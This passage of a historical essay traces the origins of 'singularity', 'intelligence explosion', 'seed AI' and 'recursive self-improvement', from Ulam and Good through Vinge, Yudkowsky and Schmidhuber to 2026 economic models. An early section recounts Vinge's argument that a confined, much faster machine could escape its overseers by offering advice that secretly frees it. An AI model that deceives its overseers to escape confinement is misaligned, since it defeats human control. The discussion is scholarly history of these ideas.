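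The essay also gives a reason to expect rapid progress, which Good never did. Animals adapt roughly as fast as natural selection works, but people can try out possibilities in their heads, which Vinge estimated solves many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that a mind running such trials at far greater speed would make a similar leap, and he saw no reason why it shouldn't create still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". This argument is an analogy with one earlier leap and doesn't include a timetable.

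Vinge expected the event within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been saying this for thirty years, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge didn't share Good's hope of a docile machine. He argued that the kind of machine Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also rejected a proposal by the nanotechnology engineer Eric Drexler to confine such machines and examine their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. At that ratio, a prisoner's year of thinking takes about half a minute of the masters' time, so the masters would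 have very little chance to notice the plan.

Vinge called a mind that is only a faster human mind weakly superhuman. Strong superhumanity means a better kind of mind. To show the difference, he asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence dealt only with the weak kind. Chalmers drew a similar distinction between speed and intelligence in 2010.

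### Whom Vinge credited

The essay doubles as a short history of the idea, arranged by decade, with thirty numbered sources at the end. For the 1950s, Vinge writes that "very few" saw the event coming, and he quotes Ulam's sentence. For the 1960s he quotes Good. He then says that recognition spread through the next decades and cites four works:

- his own story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966)
- *The End of Man?*, a book about a giant computer by the Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén, first published in 1966
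- his own *Omni* column
- Greg Bear's story "Blood Music" (1983)

Two of the four are his, but he doesn't claim to have invented the word or mention the panel of 1982.

Vinge accurately introduces Ulam's sentence as a paraphrase of von Neumann. But immediately after the quotation, he writes that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity", which is more than Ulam reported. Vinge gives a full reference to the obituary, so readers can check it, but anyone who relied on his commentary would believe that von Neumann had said the word.

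Vinge read von Neumann as "still thinking of normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect". Vinge regarded superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. He cited the molecular biologist Gunther Stent, who had predicted in 1969 that progress would end in a golden age, and noted that Stent himself named intelligence beyond the human level as something that would upset this forecast.

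In 1993 Vinge treated von Neumann's idea and his own as different. In 2008 he went further, telling Orban that if nobody makes or becomes anything smarter than humans, von Neumann's vision of progress too fast to understand "probably isn't going to happen". Von Neumann's *Fortune* essay, in which the crisis comes from ordinary technology, supports Vinge's reading of von Neumann's remark.

Vinge credited Good with having "captured the essence of the runaway", and later in the essay he called the intellectual runaway "the essence of the Singularity". In effect, he attributed the central argument to Good.

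Vinge's quotation from Good joins two excerpts with an ellipsis, which marks the omission of Good's remark that the point is seldom made outside science fiction. Like Barrat, Vinge also dropped Good's references to his own earlier publications without marking the cut, so anyone who copied the passage from Vinge's essay had no hint that the argument was older than Good's paper.

The second excerpt also stops early, at the claim that the machine will be the last invention that people need to make. Good's sentence goes on to give the reason, that the machine will lead to an intelligence explosion, and he then predicts that this will transform society "in an unimaginable way". Vinge complained that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". Vinge was right that Good did not develop the thought, but Good had already briefly stated the unpredictability for which Vinge named the singularity.

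Vinge leaves out Good's remark about science fiction but makes a similar one a few lines later, saying that perhaps science-fiction writers "felt the first concrete impact". Good thought the writers had understood the argument, while Vinge says they suffered from its conclusion, because they tried to write specific stories about the future and found "an opaque wall" across it. His examples of fiction start with Olaf Stapledon in the 1930s and don't include the pulp stories, such as Campbell's, in which machines designed better machines.

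In Vinge's "Bookworm, Run!", published in March 1966, a chimpanzee gains intelligence through a link to a computer. Vinge told Blaschke that the end of the story mentioned some consequences of such a change, but "not the term". The slides of his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005) list the story with Poul Anderson's "Kings Who Die", which had appeared four years earlier, as fiction about amplified intelligence. His 1993 essay cites Anderson's story only for the dream of connecting brains to computers.

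The essay's thirty sources don't include Turing, Butler or Solomonoff. Vinge cites Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* but not his 1966 article about self-improving programs. These omissions aren't a flaw in an essay that was mostly about the future, but they make it a poor guide to who came first, except where Vinge describes his own work.

### Whether Vinge knew Ulam's sentence in 1983

Vinge, a mathematician, could easily have seen Ulam's obituary of John von Neumann, which appeared in a journal that university mathematics libraries carry. If he read it before 1982, he was reviving Ulam's word "singularity" and proposing a new cause for the event.

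Vinge's own account suggests that he found the obituary later. In the 2001 interview, he described the panel, then the *Omni* column, then the 1993 essay, for which he "tried to look at precursors", and only then mentioned the obituary. In 2003, he similarly described Good's paper as something he had "discovered". In 2012, he said that the comparison with a black hole probably came to him while he was speaking on the panel.

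The *Omni* column fits this account because Vinge took his image from physics, while Ulam's phrase, "essential singularity," comes from complex analysis. As a mathematician, Vinge would have had a reason to keep that phrase if he had remembered it, because it suits the idea of unpredictability well.

Neither point rules out a forgotten memory, and the essay shows that Vinge had forgotten the source of another idea. He cites Good for a "Meta-Golden Rule", which he paraphrases as treating inferiors as one would like to be treated by superiors. In his list of sources he says he can't find where Good wrote or said it, though he has a "clear recollection" of hearing about it in the 1960s, and he asks readers for help. If he could remember that idea for some thirty years without its source, he could have done the same with one striking word in an obituary. The direct evidence still favours independent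 invention, while the case for borrowing rests on resemblance and opportunity.

It is harder to establish whether anyone else applied "singularity" to human history in the twenty-five years between Ulam's article and Vinge's column. The earliest example in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction is the *Omni* column, and its editors were still asking for anything older when they last revised the entry in November 2023. This is useful evidence against an earlier use in science fiction, because volunteers have searched the field for the dictionary, but they could have missed one in writing about economics or population. The entry doesn't include Ulam's sentence, although it fits part of the definition, a point at which technological innovation "radically transforms society".

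### Two other limits with dates

In this period some writers described human affairs as heading for infinity at a definite time. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, but they used other names for it.

The physicist Heinz von Foerster, with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science* in November 1960. They fitted a formula to estimates of world population over about two thousand years:

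*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

Here *N* is the number of people and *t* is the date in years. The denominator reaches zero when *t* is 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026, and *N* becomes infinite.

Von Foerster and his colleagues based the formula on the assumption that people work together against the hazards of nature, so that a larger population grows faster per head. If the growth rate per head is proportional to the population, twice as many people add four times as many people a year, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The shrinking schedule for machines follows the same pattern.

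The formula fit the data well at the time. It gives about 2.8 billion people for the start of 1960, when the true figure was about 3 billion. For 2000 it gives 6.9 billion, when there were about 6.1 billion, and for the start of 2026 it gives roughly 205 billion, when there were a little over 8 billion. In October 2026, five weeks before doomsday, the formula is wrong by a factor of about two hundred, and the gap widens every day. The growth rate peaked in the 1960s, soon after the paper appeared, and then fell because people had fewer children.

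The paper is therefore a good example of what usually happens to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Its forecast failed decades before that date, when the assumption behind it stopped holding. The models did have to be discarded, as Vinge says happens at a singularity, but the reason was a change in family size that is easy to understand.

Solomonoff's "infinity point" (1985) is closer to Vinge's subject, because the growth comes from machines that do research. It depends on a loop:

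1. A community of researchers makes computing cheaper, and a larger community does so faster.
2. Once a machine can do a researcher's work, a fixed yearly budget buys machines that join the community.
3. The larger community lowers the price more quickly, so next year's budget buys more machines than this year's did.

With people alone, the community stays the same size and the price of computing falls at a steady rate, but with machines the rate keeps rising, and the equations reach infinity after a finite time even if spending stays the same. Population growth slows if people choose to have fewer children, but Solomonoff's loop would run until it reached some limit on the machines, such as the physics of computing or the supply of materials.

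| | Von Foerster, 1960 | Solomonoff, 1985 | Vinge, 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What grows | Population | Research capacity | Intelligence |
| Why growth speeds up | More people cooperate better | Machines help to make machines cheaper | Smarter minds try out ideas faster |
| Reaches infinity | Yes | Yes | Not claimed |
| Date | 13 November 2026 | Depends on budget and starting point | Between 2005 and 2030 |
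| Name | Doomsday | Infinity point | Singularity |

Vinge is the only one of the three who used the word "singularity", and the only one who did not use the mathematics. In *Singular Visionary*, a 1995 Wired interview, the interviewer described a singularity as the point where a mathematical function "goes infinite". In the part of his answer preserved in Elon University's archive of predictions, Vinge did not mention the infinity. He explained the name by saying that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

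### Did Vinge coin the term?

When Vinge died in March 2024, obituaries credited him with coining the term. Interviewers had said so for years, and the 2012 interview opens by calling him famous for it. Whether they are right depends on which term they mean.

Ulam had written "singularity" for a turning point in human history a quarter of a century before *Omni* printed Vinge's column, as Vinge himself told readers in 1993. Vinge can still be credited with the first use of the word in print for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, and his own dated text is the strongest kind of evidence for this. *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) reproduces a scan of the *Omni* page as the first use of the term "in its contemporary technological context".

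The origin of the phrase "technological singularity" is a little less certain. Vinge said he used it at the conference in 1982, but the passage quoted from *Omni* contains only "singularity". The full phrase was in print by 1993, in the title of the essay. Vinge probably coined it, since nobody has found an earlier use by anyone else, but his memory is the only evidence for the 1982 date.

Some accounts date his contribution ten years too late. History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* dates the *Omni* column to January 1993, only two months before the essay. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, an online symposium organised by the economist Robin Hanson, says Vinge spoke about the idea in the 1980s but calls the 1993 essay his first article on it. Orban, in the tribute that introduces his interview, says that Vinge presented the concept at NASA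 in 1993. He correctly says that Vinge was reintroducing a word, but he also places von Neumann and Ulam's idea in the 1940s. That date is not in Ulam's sentence, and Vinge did not correct it.

Vinge claimed less credit than his obituaries gave him. He told the 2012 interviewers that the idea of superhuman AI went back at least to the 1950s, and that the notion of an unintelligible future was probably "lurking out there too". He thought only the term he used on the panel had made "a special difference".

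## The terms "seed AI" and "recursive self-improvement"

The term "seed AI" came out of a September 1998 debate about Vinge's singularity between Robin Hanson and members of the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. The philosopher Max More had commented that he didn't doubt people would build an AI as intelligent as themselves, but doubted that it would immediately become drastically more intelligent. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought this was the best objection anyone had raised. He began listing which properties of an AI would decide the question, and realised that the list needed its own web page.

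### "Seed AI", 1998 to 2001

Yudkowsky announced the half-finished page *Coding A Transhuman AI* on 7 September 1998. Its alternative titles included "The Art of Seed AIs", and its table of contents listed a section called "Seed AIs". No earlier use of the term "seed AI" is known.

The date is secure because *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* dates the debate to 6 to 19 September, and by 8 September Hanson was repeating "seed AI" in quotation marks, as people do with a term that is new to them. The announcement is also better evidence than the web page, because Yudkowsky kept rewriting the page. For example, he released a new version, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, on 18 May 2000 (Yudkowsky, 2000).

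On 24 November 1999, when another list member dismissed seed AI as a version of the evolution of life, Yudkowsky (1999) replied, "I was the person who invented the term". The other member said he had seen the term on a philosophy list about eight months earlier and taken it for a fancy name for artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in software. Yudkowsky answered that he had published it before that, which the 1998 announcement confirms, but allowed that artificial-life researchers might have reinvented it with a different meaning. The *Seed AI* page on LessWrong, a website he founded, credits him with the term but omits these details.

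His definition in 1999 was an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture, meaning the way its parts fit together. The 1998 messages describe how this was supposed to work:

1. Programmers write an AI that can understand programs, including its own.
2. The AI makes its code more efficient, so the same thinking takes less computing power.
3. It uses the spare power to think better, and finds further savings.
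4. Once it understands its architecture, it can design new abilities as well as speeding up the old ones.
5. It continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware, or until it is intelligent enough to make better hardware with nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky expected step 4 to be the main obstacle. In *Human AI to superhuman* (1998), he predicted that progress would stall there, then rise sharply from below the human level and quickly pass it.

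Yudkowsky explained the jump with an example. Suppose a crude seed AI needs a hundred times the power of a human brain to run. If it learns to use its hardware as efficiently as a brain does, its old intelligence takes up only 1% of the machine, and the other 99% is available for something better. But if its programmers were more efficient than evolution, and the AI reached human ability on a tenth of a brain's power, it would have no large reserve to draw on and might stay at the human level for years. He guessed that ten years was the upper limit. Yudkowsky therefore acknowledged that More's objection was possible, though he thought it unlikely.

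A seed AI was still only a proposal in 2001. By that summer Yudkowsky had put a longer treatment online, "General Intelligence and Seed AI". *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) sets the first goal as getting the AI's parts to work separately. The second is getting them to produce one thought together, which the programmers would have planned in every detail.

### How a seed AI differs from Good's machine

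In Good's famous passage, a machine designs a better, separate machine, which designs another. Yudkowsky's AI works on itself, and he thought this difference was important. In a reply to Hanson on 8 September 1998, he described evolution improving people as "A" being optimised by "B" (Yudkowsky, 1998). If people took control of their own genes, there would be a longer loop through both A and B. A seed AI is "C" being optimised by "C", which he thought had never happened in nature.

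The difference between building a better machine and improving oneself is smaller than it seems. Good suggested that a machine unwilling to be replaced could improve itself instead, and a program that writes a better copy of itself and then shuts down has done much the same thing as one that edits its own code. Two other differences matter more. Good derived his machine's ability to design from the premise that it already surpassed everyone at every intellectual activity, while Yudkowsky expected the process to start in a system below the human level. Good's machine also had to build something, whereas a seed AI could improve a great deal by changing software on the computer it already had. Minsky's 1966 sentence about a machine that improves itself and its model of itself is closer to a seed AI than anything in Good's passage, though the resemblance doesn't show that Yudkowsky had read it.

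Hanson based three objections on the history of human progress. First, people make the large, easy improvements early, which offsets the advantage of being smarter later. Second, growth is social, so the whole economy improves together and no single creature does it alone. Third, large, easy improvements are rare, so most progress is an accumulation of small ones. He saw no reason to expect one isolated program to find a long series of large improvements.

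Yudkowsky answered that AI and evolution had both advanced by breakthroughs followed by bottlenecks, and that feedback would make the breakthroughs sharper. He also said that he had designed the AI and this was how he thought it would work, which is a weak argument because he hadn't built it. But he did identify that they disagreed about whether each gain in intelligence yields enough efficiency to "sustain the reaction".

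### "Recursive self-improvement" and its uncertain origin

In 1998 Yudkowsky usually wrote "self-enhancement" and "self-enhancing", and by May 2000 he was writing about a "self-improving" AI. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" appears in the abstract of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a long paper he circulated in 2002. He argued there that minds in general could have several advantages over evolved ones, "especially with respect to recursive self-improvement".

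He may have used it earlier. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites his work from 2001 for the term, and explains it as improvement in a system's capacity to improve, rather than in its performance on a task. Good drew much the same distinction in 1958, between learning and learning of type II.

Economists dated the phrase differently in two 2026 papers. In June, Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, listed Yudkowsky's definition under 2007, when the 2002 paper was published in a book. In September, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, called the origin "not clear" and wrote that Yudkowsky popularised the term in 2001 and 2008 and "plausibly" originated it.

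The September wording is better. "Seed AI" is an unusual metaphor, and two people would be unlikely to choose it independently for the same idea. "Recursive self-improvement" joins two expressions that any programmer might have put together, so an earlier use is quite possible. The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had already designed several programs that improve the way they learn, introduced the closely related term "incremental self-improvement" in *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (1995).

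### EURISKO: a program that changed its own rules of thumb

The American AI researcher Douglas Lenat had a self-improving program running in the early 1980s, without needing any of these terms to build it. His first well-known program, the Automated Mathematician, searched for mathematical concepts using heuristics, or rules of thumb for what to try next. These guided how it proposed a concept, extended it and judged the result.

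Its successor, EURISKO, could also work on its own heuristics. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Lenat wrote the heuristics as objects in the programming language Lisp, so EURISKO could generate new ones, modify old ones and test them. As an invented example, suppose one rule is to examine extreme cases, and another is to narrow any rule that usually wastes time. The program can apply the second rule to the first and produce a version that examines extreme cases only in geometry. If that version does better in tests, the program has improved one of its own methods and can use it the next time it works on its methods.

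This has the form of feedback, but EURISKO relied heavily on its user to interpret its output and remove unproductive lines of work, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the program.

EURISKO influenced the seed AI proposal directly. Yudkowsky listed it among AI's few "big wins" in 1998 and guessed, as he thought Lenat had, that the key to going further was adding new domains. He thought EURISKO had stalled because it couldn't program new domains for itself, and in *Singularity Analysis* he treated this as a precedent for where a seed AI would get stuck. Hanson replied that Lenat himself had drawn the opposite lesson. Lenat thought people had already found most of the big wins and progress now depended on collecting many small pieces of knowledge, as he went on to do in his Cyc project. Yudkowsky (1998) answered, "Lenat's wrong", and pointed out that Cyc had failed to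 meet its main goals. Cyc's troubles are evidence against Lenat's method, but they don't show that a program like EURISKO could have kept going.

### Schmidhuber's thesis and the Gödel machine

In his diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning, or on learning how to learn*, Schmidhuber (1987) made the learning method itself something to be learned. He begins the abstract, which appears in Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming, by claiming that a small number of algorithms can't capture the essence of learning and that a learner needs a range of strategies for different situations.

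The thesis used genetic programming, in which a computer makes altered copies of programs and keeps those that do best. In slides that the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from AI, put online, Schmidhuber (2017) described the thesis as genetic programming applied recursively to itself. In outline:

1. At the lowest level, programs try to solve a problem, and the best survive.
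2. At the next level, programs produce the alterations to the first group. They do well if the programs they produce do well.
3. At the level above, programs alter the alterers, and so on.

The subtitle, "The meta-meta-... hook", refers to this stack. The stack closely resembles Good's hierarchy of types of learning, but Schmidhuber's version is a procedure for a computer. There is no sign that he took the idea from Good.

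The hard part is deciding which changes to keep, since a change that helps today may do harm later. In the 1990s Schmidhuber and his colleagues worked on a method in which a system alters its own behaviour, checks whether its rewards speed up over the long term, and undoes the changes that didn't help. The method judges changes by experience, which can mislead.

His Gödel machine of 2003 demands a proof instead. It is a theoretical design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code:

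1. The program begins with a formal description of itself, its surroundings and what counts as success.
2. While it works on its ordinary tasks, it also searches for proofs about possible changes to its code.
3. For each change, it needs to prove that it can expect to do better by making the change than by leaving its code alone.
4. If it finds such a proof, it makes the change. If not, it carries on as before.

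The machine can also replace its search for proofs, on the same condition, because the search is part of its code. Schmidhuber named the machine after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how formal statements can refer to themselves.

The proof requirement is so strict that the machine might never change itself. Suppose a new way of planning deliveries would almost certainly save time, but the saving depends on how customers behave. The machine has to pass up the improvement unless its description of the world is good enough to support a proof. If that description is wrong, even a valid proof can lead to a bad change. The design therefore precisely defines a useful self-modification, but doesn't show that a machine would find many of them, as an intelligence explosion requires.

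| Design | What it changes | How it decides whether to keep a change |
|---|---|---|
| EURISKO, early 1980s | Its heuristics | Tests, with a lot of help from the user |
| Schmidhuber's thesis, 1987 | The programs that alter other programs | How well their products do |
| Self-modifying systems, 1990s | Its own behaviour | Whether rewards speed up over time |
| Seed AI, 1998 to 2001 | Its source code and architecture | Its own understanding of the code |
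| Gödel machine, 2003 | Any part of its code | A formal proof |

### What Schmidhuber claims

In his 2017 slides, Schmidhuber called the thesis the "first concrete design of recursively self-improving AI". He credited Good with "informal remarks on an intelligence explosion" and listed his own algorithms from 1987, 1993, 1994 and 2003.

Schmidhuber (2020) described the thesis more modestly in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, as his first publication on "metalearning or learning to learn". His USI university profile, *Juergen Schmidhuber*, goes further and credits his group with having "established the field" of recursive self-improvement in universal problem solvers.

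The latest version appears in a July 2026 survey by Ren and colleagues, with Schmidhuber as the last of twelve authors. They write that early work on concrete self-improvement algorithms "dates back to" Schmidhuber's thesis, and that Good's intelligence explosion remained an idea with no mathematical or algorithmic framework.

Good argued that machines would improve machines, but he never specified a procedure for doing so. Someone who wrote down such a procedure deserves separate credit. The university library's record confirms the title, author and year of Schmidhuber's thesis.

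The claim that Schmidhuber was first is harder to accept because Lenat's EURISKO came earlier. Ren and colleagues describe EURISKO as a system that generated, modified and tested its own problem-solving strategies. They distinguish it from Schmidhuber's work by its dependence on the user, a criticism they take from his thesis. Schmidhuber has a good case for being first if a concrete design has to evaluate its own changes, but Lenat was first if it only has to change its own methods. Everyone who makes the distinction here has an interest in it, since Schmidhuber wrote the thesis and co-wrote the survey.

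Schmidhuber also applies the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to work done before it became standard. He uses it for the 1987 design, although the thesis title has "self-referential learning" and the 1995 report has "incremental self-improvement". He also summarises Good's remarks as an explosion "through recursive self-improvement". Neither description is misleading about the substance, but neither is evidence of who coined the phrase.

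The Gödel machine has been influential. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, lists Good's paper as its first reference and the Gödel machine as its second. Its later references include a "Gödel agent" from 2024 and a "Darwin Gödel machine" from 2025. The 1987 thesis has been less influential. Yudkowsky's 1998 list of big wins in AI includes EURISKO but not the thesis.

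### How Yudkowsky credits Good

Yudkowsky has never presented the intelligence explosion as his own idea. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) begins by attributing the thesis to Good and quotes Good's famous passage on the first page. Yudkowsky adds that "Many have since gone on to question Good's unquestionably", referring to Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

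Yudkowsky's summary changes Good's argument slightly. In it, a sufficiently advanced machine could build "a smarter version of itself", whereas Good wrote that it could design "even better machines", which needn't be versions of the designer. A reader who knows Good only through this paper could easily conclude that he described a seed AI. Yudkowsky also cites only Good's 1965 paper, not his IBM lecture seven years earlier.

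Yudkowsky claimed as his own contribution the question of how much further improvement each improvement produces. He explained it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. When *k* is below 1, a reaction dies away. In Fermi's reactor *k* reached 1.0006, and the output doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down 28 minutes later, after 14 doublings had multiplied the output by about 16,000.

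Yudkowsky applied the same idea to intelligence, with a warning that he didn't mean it as an argument by analogy:

- Below 1, improvements get harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them. He called this a fizzle.
- Slightly above 1, AI speeds up the world economy gradually, and the economy as a whole does more of the work than any single AI. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
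- Far above 1, an AI can quickly reinvest its gains in its own software and hardware, and an explosion follows.

This restates the "sustain the reaction" question from 1998 and names the unknown number. Good had spoken of a critical size in his lecture, but he treated it as a threshold that a capable enough machine would cross. Yudkowsky thought a machine's returns might stay below the threshold however intelligent it was.

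### What the term means in 2026

"Recursive self-improvement" is now often used for AI that helps with research on later AI. In *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic defined it, in a passage that Cunningham quotes, as an AI "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and they say that AI hasn't reached that point yet. Good described the same idea, but the name came from elsewhere. The idea doesn't require a program to rewrite its own code while it runs, since a company's next model is usually a separate system that researchers train and test before it replaces the old one.

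Clark also gave a weaker meaning in his newsletter. He called the autonomous successor the "maximalist" version and distinguished it from a "prosaic" one, in which productivity gains at AI companies compound but people can still do much of the work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also uses the weaker meaning, describing a loop that includes AI agents, people, automated tests and computing infrastructure. On this account, the process is recursive because gains from one cycle add to the capacity for further gains, and using more AI in research isn't enough by itself.

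Cunningham and colleagues point out that, under its loosest definitions, the term could cover almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. They prefer to ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same.

Their basic model has two loops. The first runs from the current quality of the algorithms to the discovery of new ones. The second runs from better algorithms to more capable AI, which then helps to find better algorithms. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Progress accelerates if:

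(effect of existing algorithms on new discoveries) + (effect of algorithms on AI capability × effect of AI capability on new discoveries) > 1

Suppose, for illustration, that these three elasticities are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5. The total is 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7, so a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of discovery by only 0.7%. The algorithms keep getting better, but their percentage growth slows. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and the third elasticity rises to 1, the total is 1.1 and percentage growth speeds up.

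Using a capability index from the research organisation Epoch AI, Cunningham and colleagues then calculated that a one-unit gain would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. They roughly estimate that the actual effect since the launch of coding agents is 9%. They think the effect has been growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The 9% depends on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which the economists admit is weak evidence. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) has a similar threshold, a "reproduction number" that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder. In that model, an AI company can cross the threshold before anyone notices progress speeding up.

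Cunningham and colleagues also use Good's term "intelligence explosion" in a new sense, to mean AI capability going to infinity in a finite time. That fits the shrinking schedule but not the steady one, while Good's argument covers both. They cite his claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow as an example of people treating full automation of AI research as enough to cause one. It isn't enough if ideas become harder to find fast enough. Their criticism of "unquestionably" is fair, but Good started from a machine far better than every researcher, not one that merely replaces them, and in 1962 he had considered that intelligence might have a limit.

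| Text of 2026 | What it covers | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Favaro and Clark, Anthropic | An AI that designs and develops its successor autonomously | Nobody in the quoted definition |
| Clark's "prosaic" version | A compounding speed-up at AI companies | Nobody in the quoted definition |
| *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* | A feedback process that can include people | Good for the idea |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Several inconsistent meanings, so they define their own terms | Good for the argument, Yudkowsky probably for the phrase |
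| *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* | Gains in the capacity to improve | Good for the idea, Yudkowsky for codifying the term, Schmidhuber for its strictest mathematical form |

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) also traces the idea back to Good, with the sensible qualification "at least". Researchers who give any history thus nearly always begin with his 1965 paper, and the more careful ones credit Yudkowsky separately for the phrase. Anthropic writes "This is called recursive self-improvement" in its definition, as if the term were already in common use.

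## How books and reference works merged the credits

Few people read Ulam's obituary of von Neumann or Good's paper. Most rely on popular books, magazines and encyclopedias, whose writers have changed the credits in two ways. Some quoted Ulam's summary of a conversation as von Neumann's own words. Others treated Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity as one idea, and so credited Good with originating a concept he never named.

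### From Ulam's summary to von Neumann's "quotation"

Ulam's sentence opens with "One conversation centered on". Those words show that he is summarising, and the rest of the sentence depends on them grammatically, so a writer would have to edit the sentence to present it as a quotation from von Neumann. Vinge kept the opening when he quoted the sentence in 1993.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who became the best-known popular writer on the singularity, wrote that in the 1950s von Neumann "was quoted as saying" that technology seemed to be approaching a singularity. Kurzweil replaced Ulam's words about changes in human life with an ellipsis and put most of the rest in quotation marks. The date is right, since Ulam's obituary of von Neumann came out in 1958, but Ulam hadn't quoted von Neumann. Kurzweil's endnote cites the obituary, so readers can check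 this.

Computerwoche's *QuickStudy*, an explainer from a German computing magazine, cuts the quotation in the same place. The article discusses Kurzweil next, so the writer may have copied the quotation from him, though the matching cut is the only evidence. The writer also made a new mistake by using the date of Ulam's article for von Neumann's remark, placing it "in a 1958 conversation". Von Neumann had died in February 1957.

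The version in *Forbes* is further from the original. As Smith reproduces it, technological progress and changes in human life "give the appearance" of approaching a singularity, where Ulam wrote "which gives the appearance". Someone dropped "which" and made the verb plural, turning a fragment of Ulam's sentence into a complete sentence that von Neumann could have spoken. Smith corrected the attribution but still called the line the first quotation to use "singularity" in a way that "has come to be related to AI". That wording is accurate because it leaves open whether the speaker had AI in mind.

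Kurzweil's authority also helped to spread the attribution. The third edition of von Neumann's *The Computer & the Brain* (2012) has a foreword by Kurzweil. The blog post *Future Studies can have great relevance to economics* correctly describes Ulam's sentence as part of a conversation summary, but two sentences later reports that Kurzweil cited "von Neumann's use of the term" in that foreword. A reader could easily conclude that the term appears in von Neumann's own text. Kurzweil's foreword was written 55 years after von Neumann's death, so it is no closer to the conversation than any other modern text.

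Wikipedia's article on the singularity has become more cautious. An older version called von Neumann the first person "to use the concept" in a technological context, while the current one calls him the first person "known to have discussed" a singularity in technological progress. The new wording is better, because Ulam did report a discussion. But if Ulam was the other person in it, he has an equal claim to be the first, and his report is the only written evidence that it took place.

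For that claim, the editors cite Vinge's essay and page 233 of *The Technological Singularity* (2015) by Murray Shanahan, a British professor of cognitive robotics. They then cite Ulam for the sentence itself. Of the three, only Ulam could have heard von Neumann speak on the subject. Vinge was twelve when von Neumann died and took the sentence from Ulam. Shanahan published his book 58 years after von Neumann's death, so he could add evidence only by citing another document, and nobody has produced one.

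The encyclopedia's quotation has also become less accurate. The older version dropped "ever" from "ever accelerating progress", and the current one also drops "the mode of" before "human life". Neither cut is marked with an ellipsis. The changes hardly affect the meaning, and editors probably made them to tidy the prose.

*Halfway to the Singularity*, a 2025 blog post, credits von Neumann with the thought and Ulam with reporting it. The post explains "Neumann's observation" as the claim that more advanced technology makes further development faster. Ulam's sentence describes progress as accelerating but gives no such mechanism. Von Neumann's *Fortune* essay is a much better source for that idea.

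| Text | What happens to Ulam's sentence | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Quoted in full as a paraphrase, with a comment that von Neumann used the term | Ulam |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Shortened and presented as a quotation | Ulam, in an endnote |
| Computerwoche | The same cut, with the conversation moved to 1958 | Ulam, by name |
| *Forbes* | Rewritten as a complete sentence by von Neumann | Von Neumann's name and the year 1958 |
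| Online encyclopedia, current version | Lightly altered inside quotation marks | Vinge, Shanahan and Ulam |
| *Halfway to the Singularity*, 2025 | Partly quoted, with a mechanism added | Ulam |

None of these texts adds a letter, a diary entry or a second witness, so the number of books that repeat the attribution has no bearing on whether von Neumann used the word.

### How Good's explosion became "the singularity"

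Chalmers wrote in 2010 that the intelligence explosion "is now often known as" the singularity, and that Good set out the basic argument in 1965. The first statement is about how people used the word "singularity" in 2010. Chalmers doesn't claim that Good used the word or that nobody had made the argument before. Good's 1958 lecture doesn't contradict Chalmers, since the 1965 paper does set out the argument.

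A careless reader can still combine the two statements. If the explosion is the singularity, and Good set out the argument for the explosion, then Good seems to have originated the singularity. History of Information makes roughly this claim. The title of its entry credits Good with originating "the Concept of the Technological Singularity", while the text uses the slightly more careful wording "the concept later known as" the technological singularity.

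Even the more careful wording is correct only if Good was the first to have the concept and Vinge later named that same concept. The first condition is harder to defend because the entry describes the concept as one that "anticipates the eventual existence of superhuman intelligence". By that description, Samuel Butler had it in 1863 and Turing had it in 1951. Good added the idea that machines would design better machines, which the entry's description leaves out, though the passage from Good that follows includes it.

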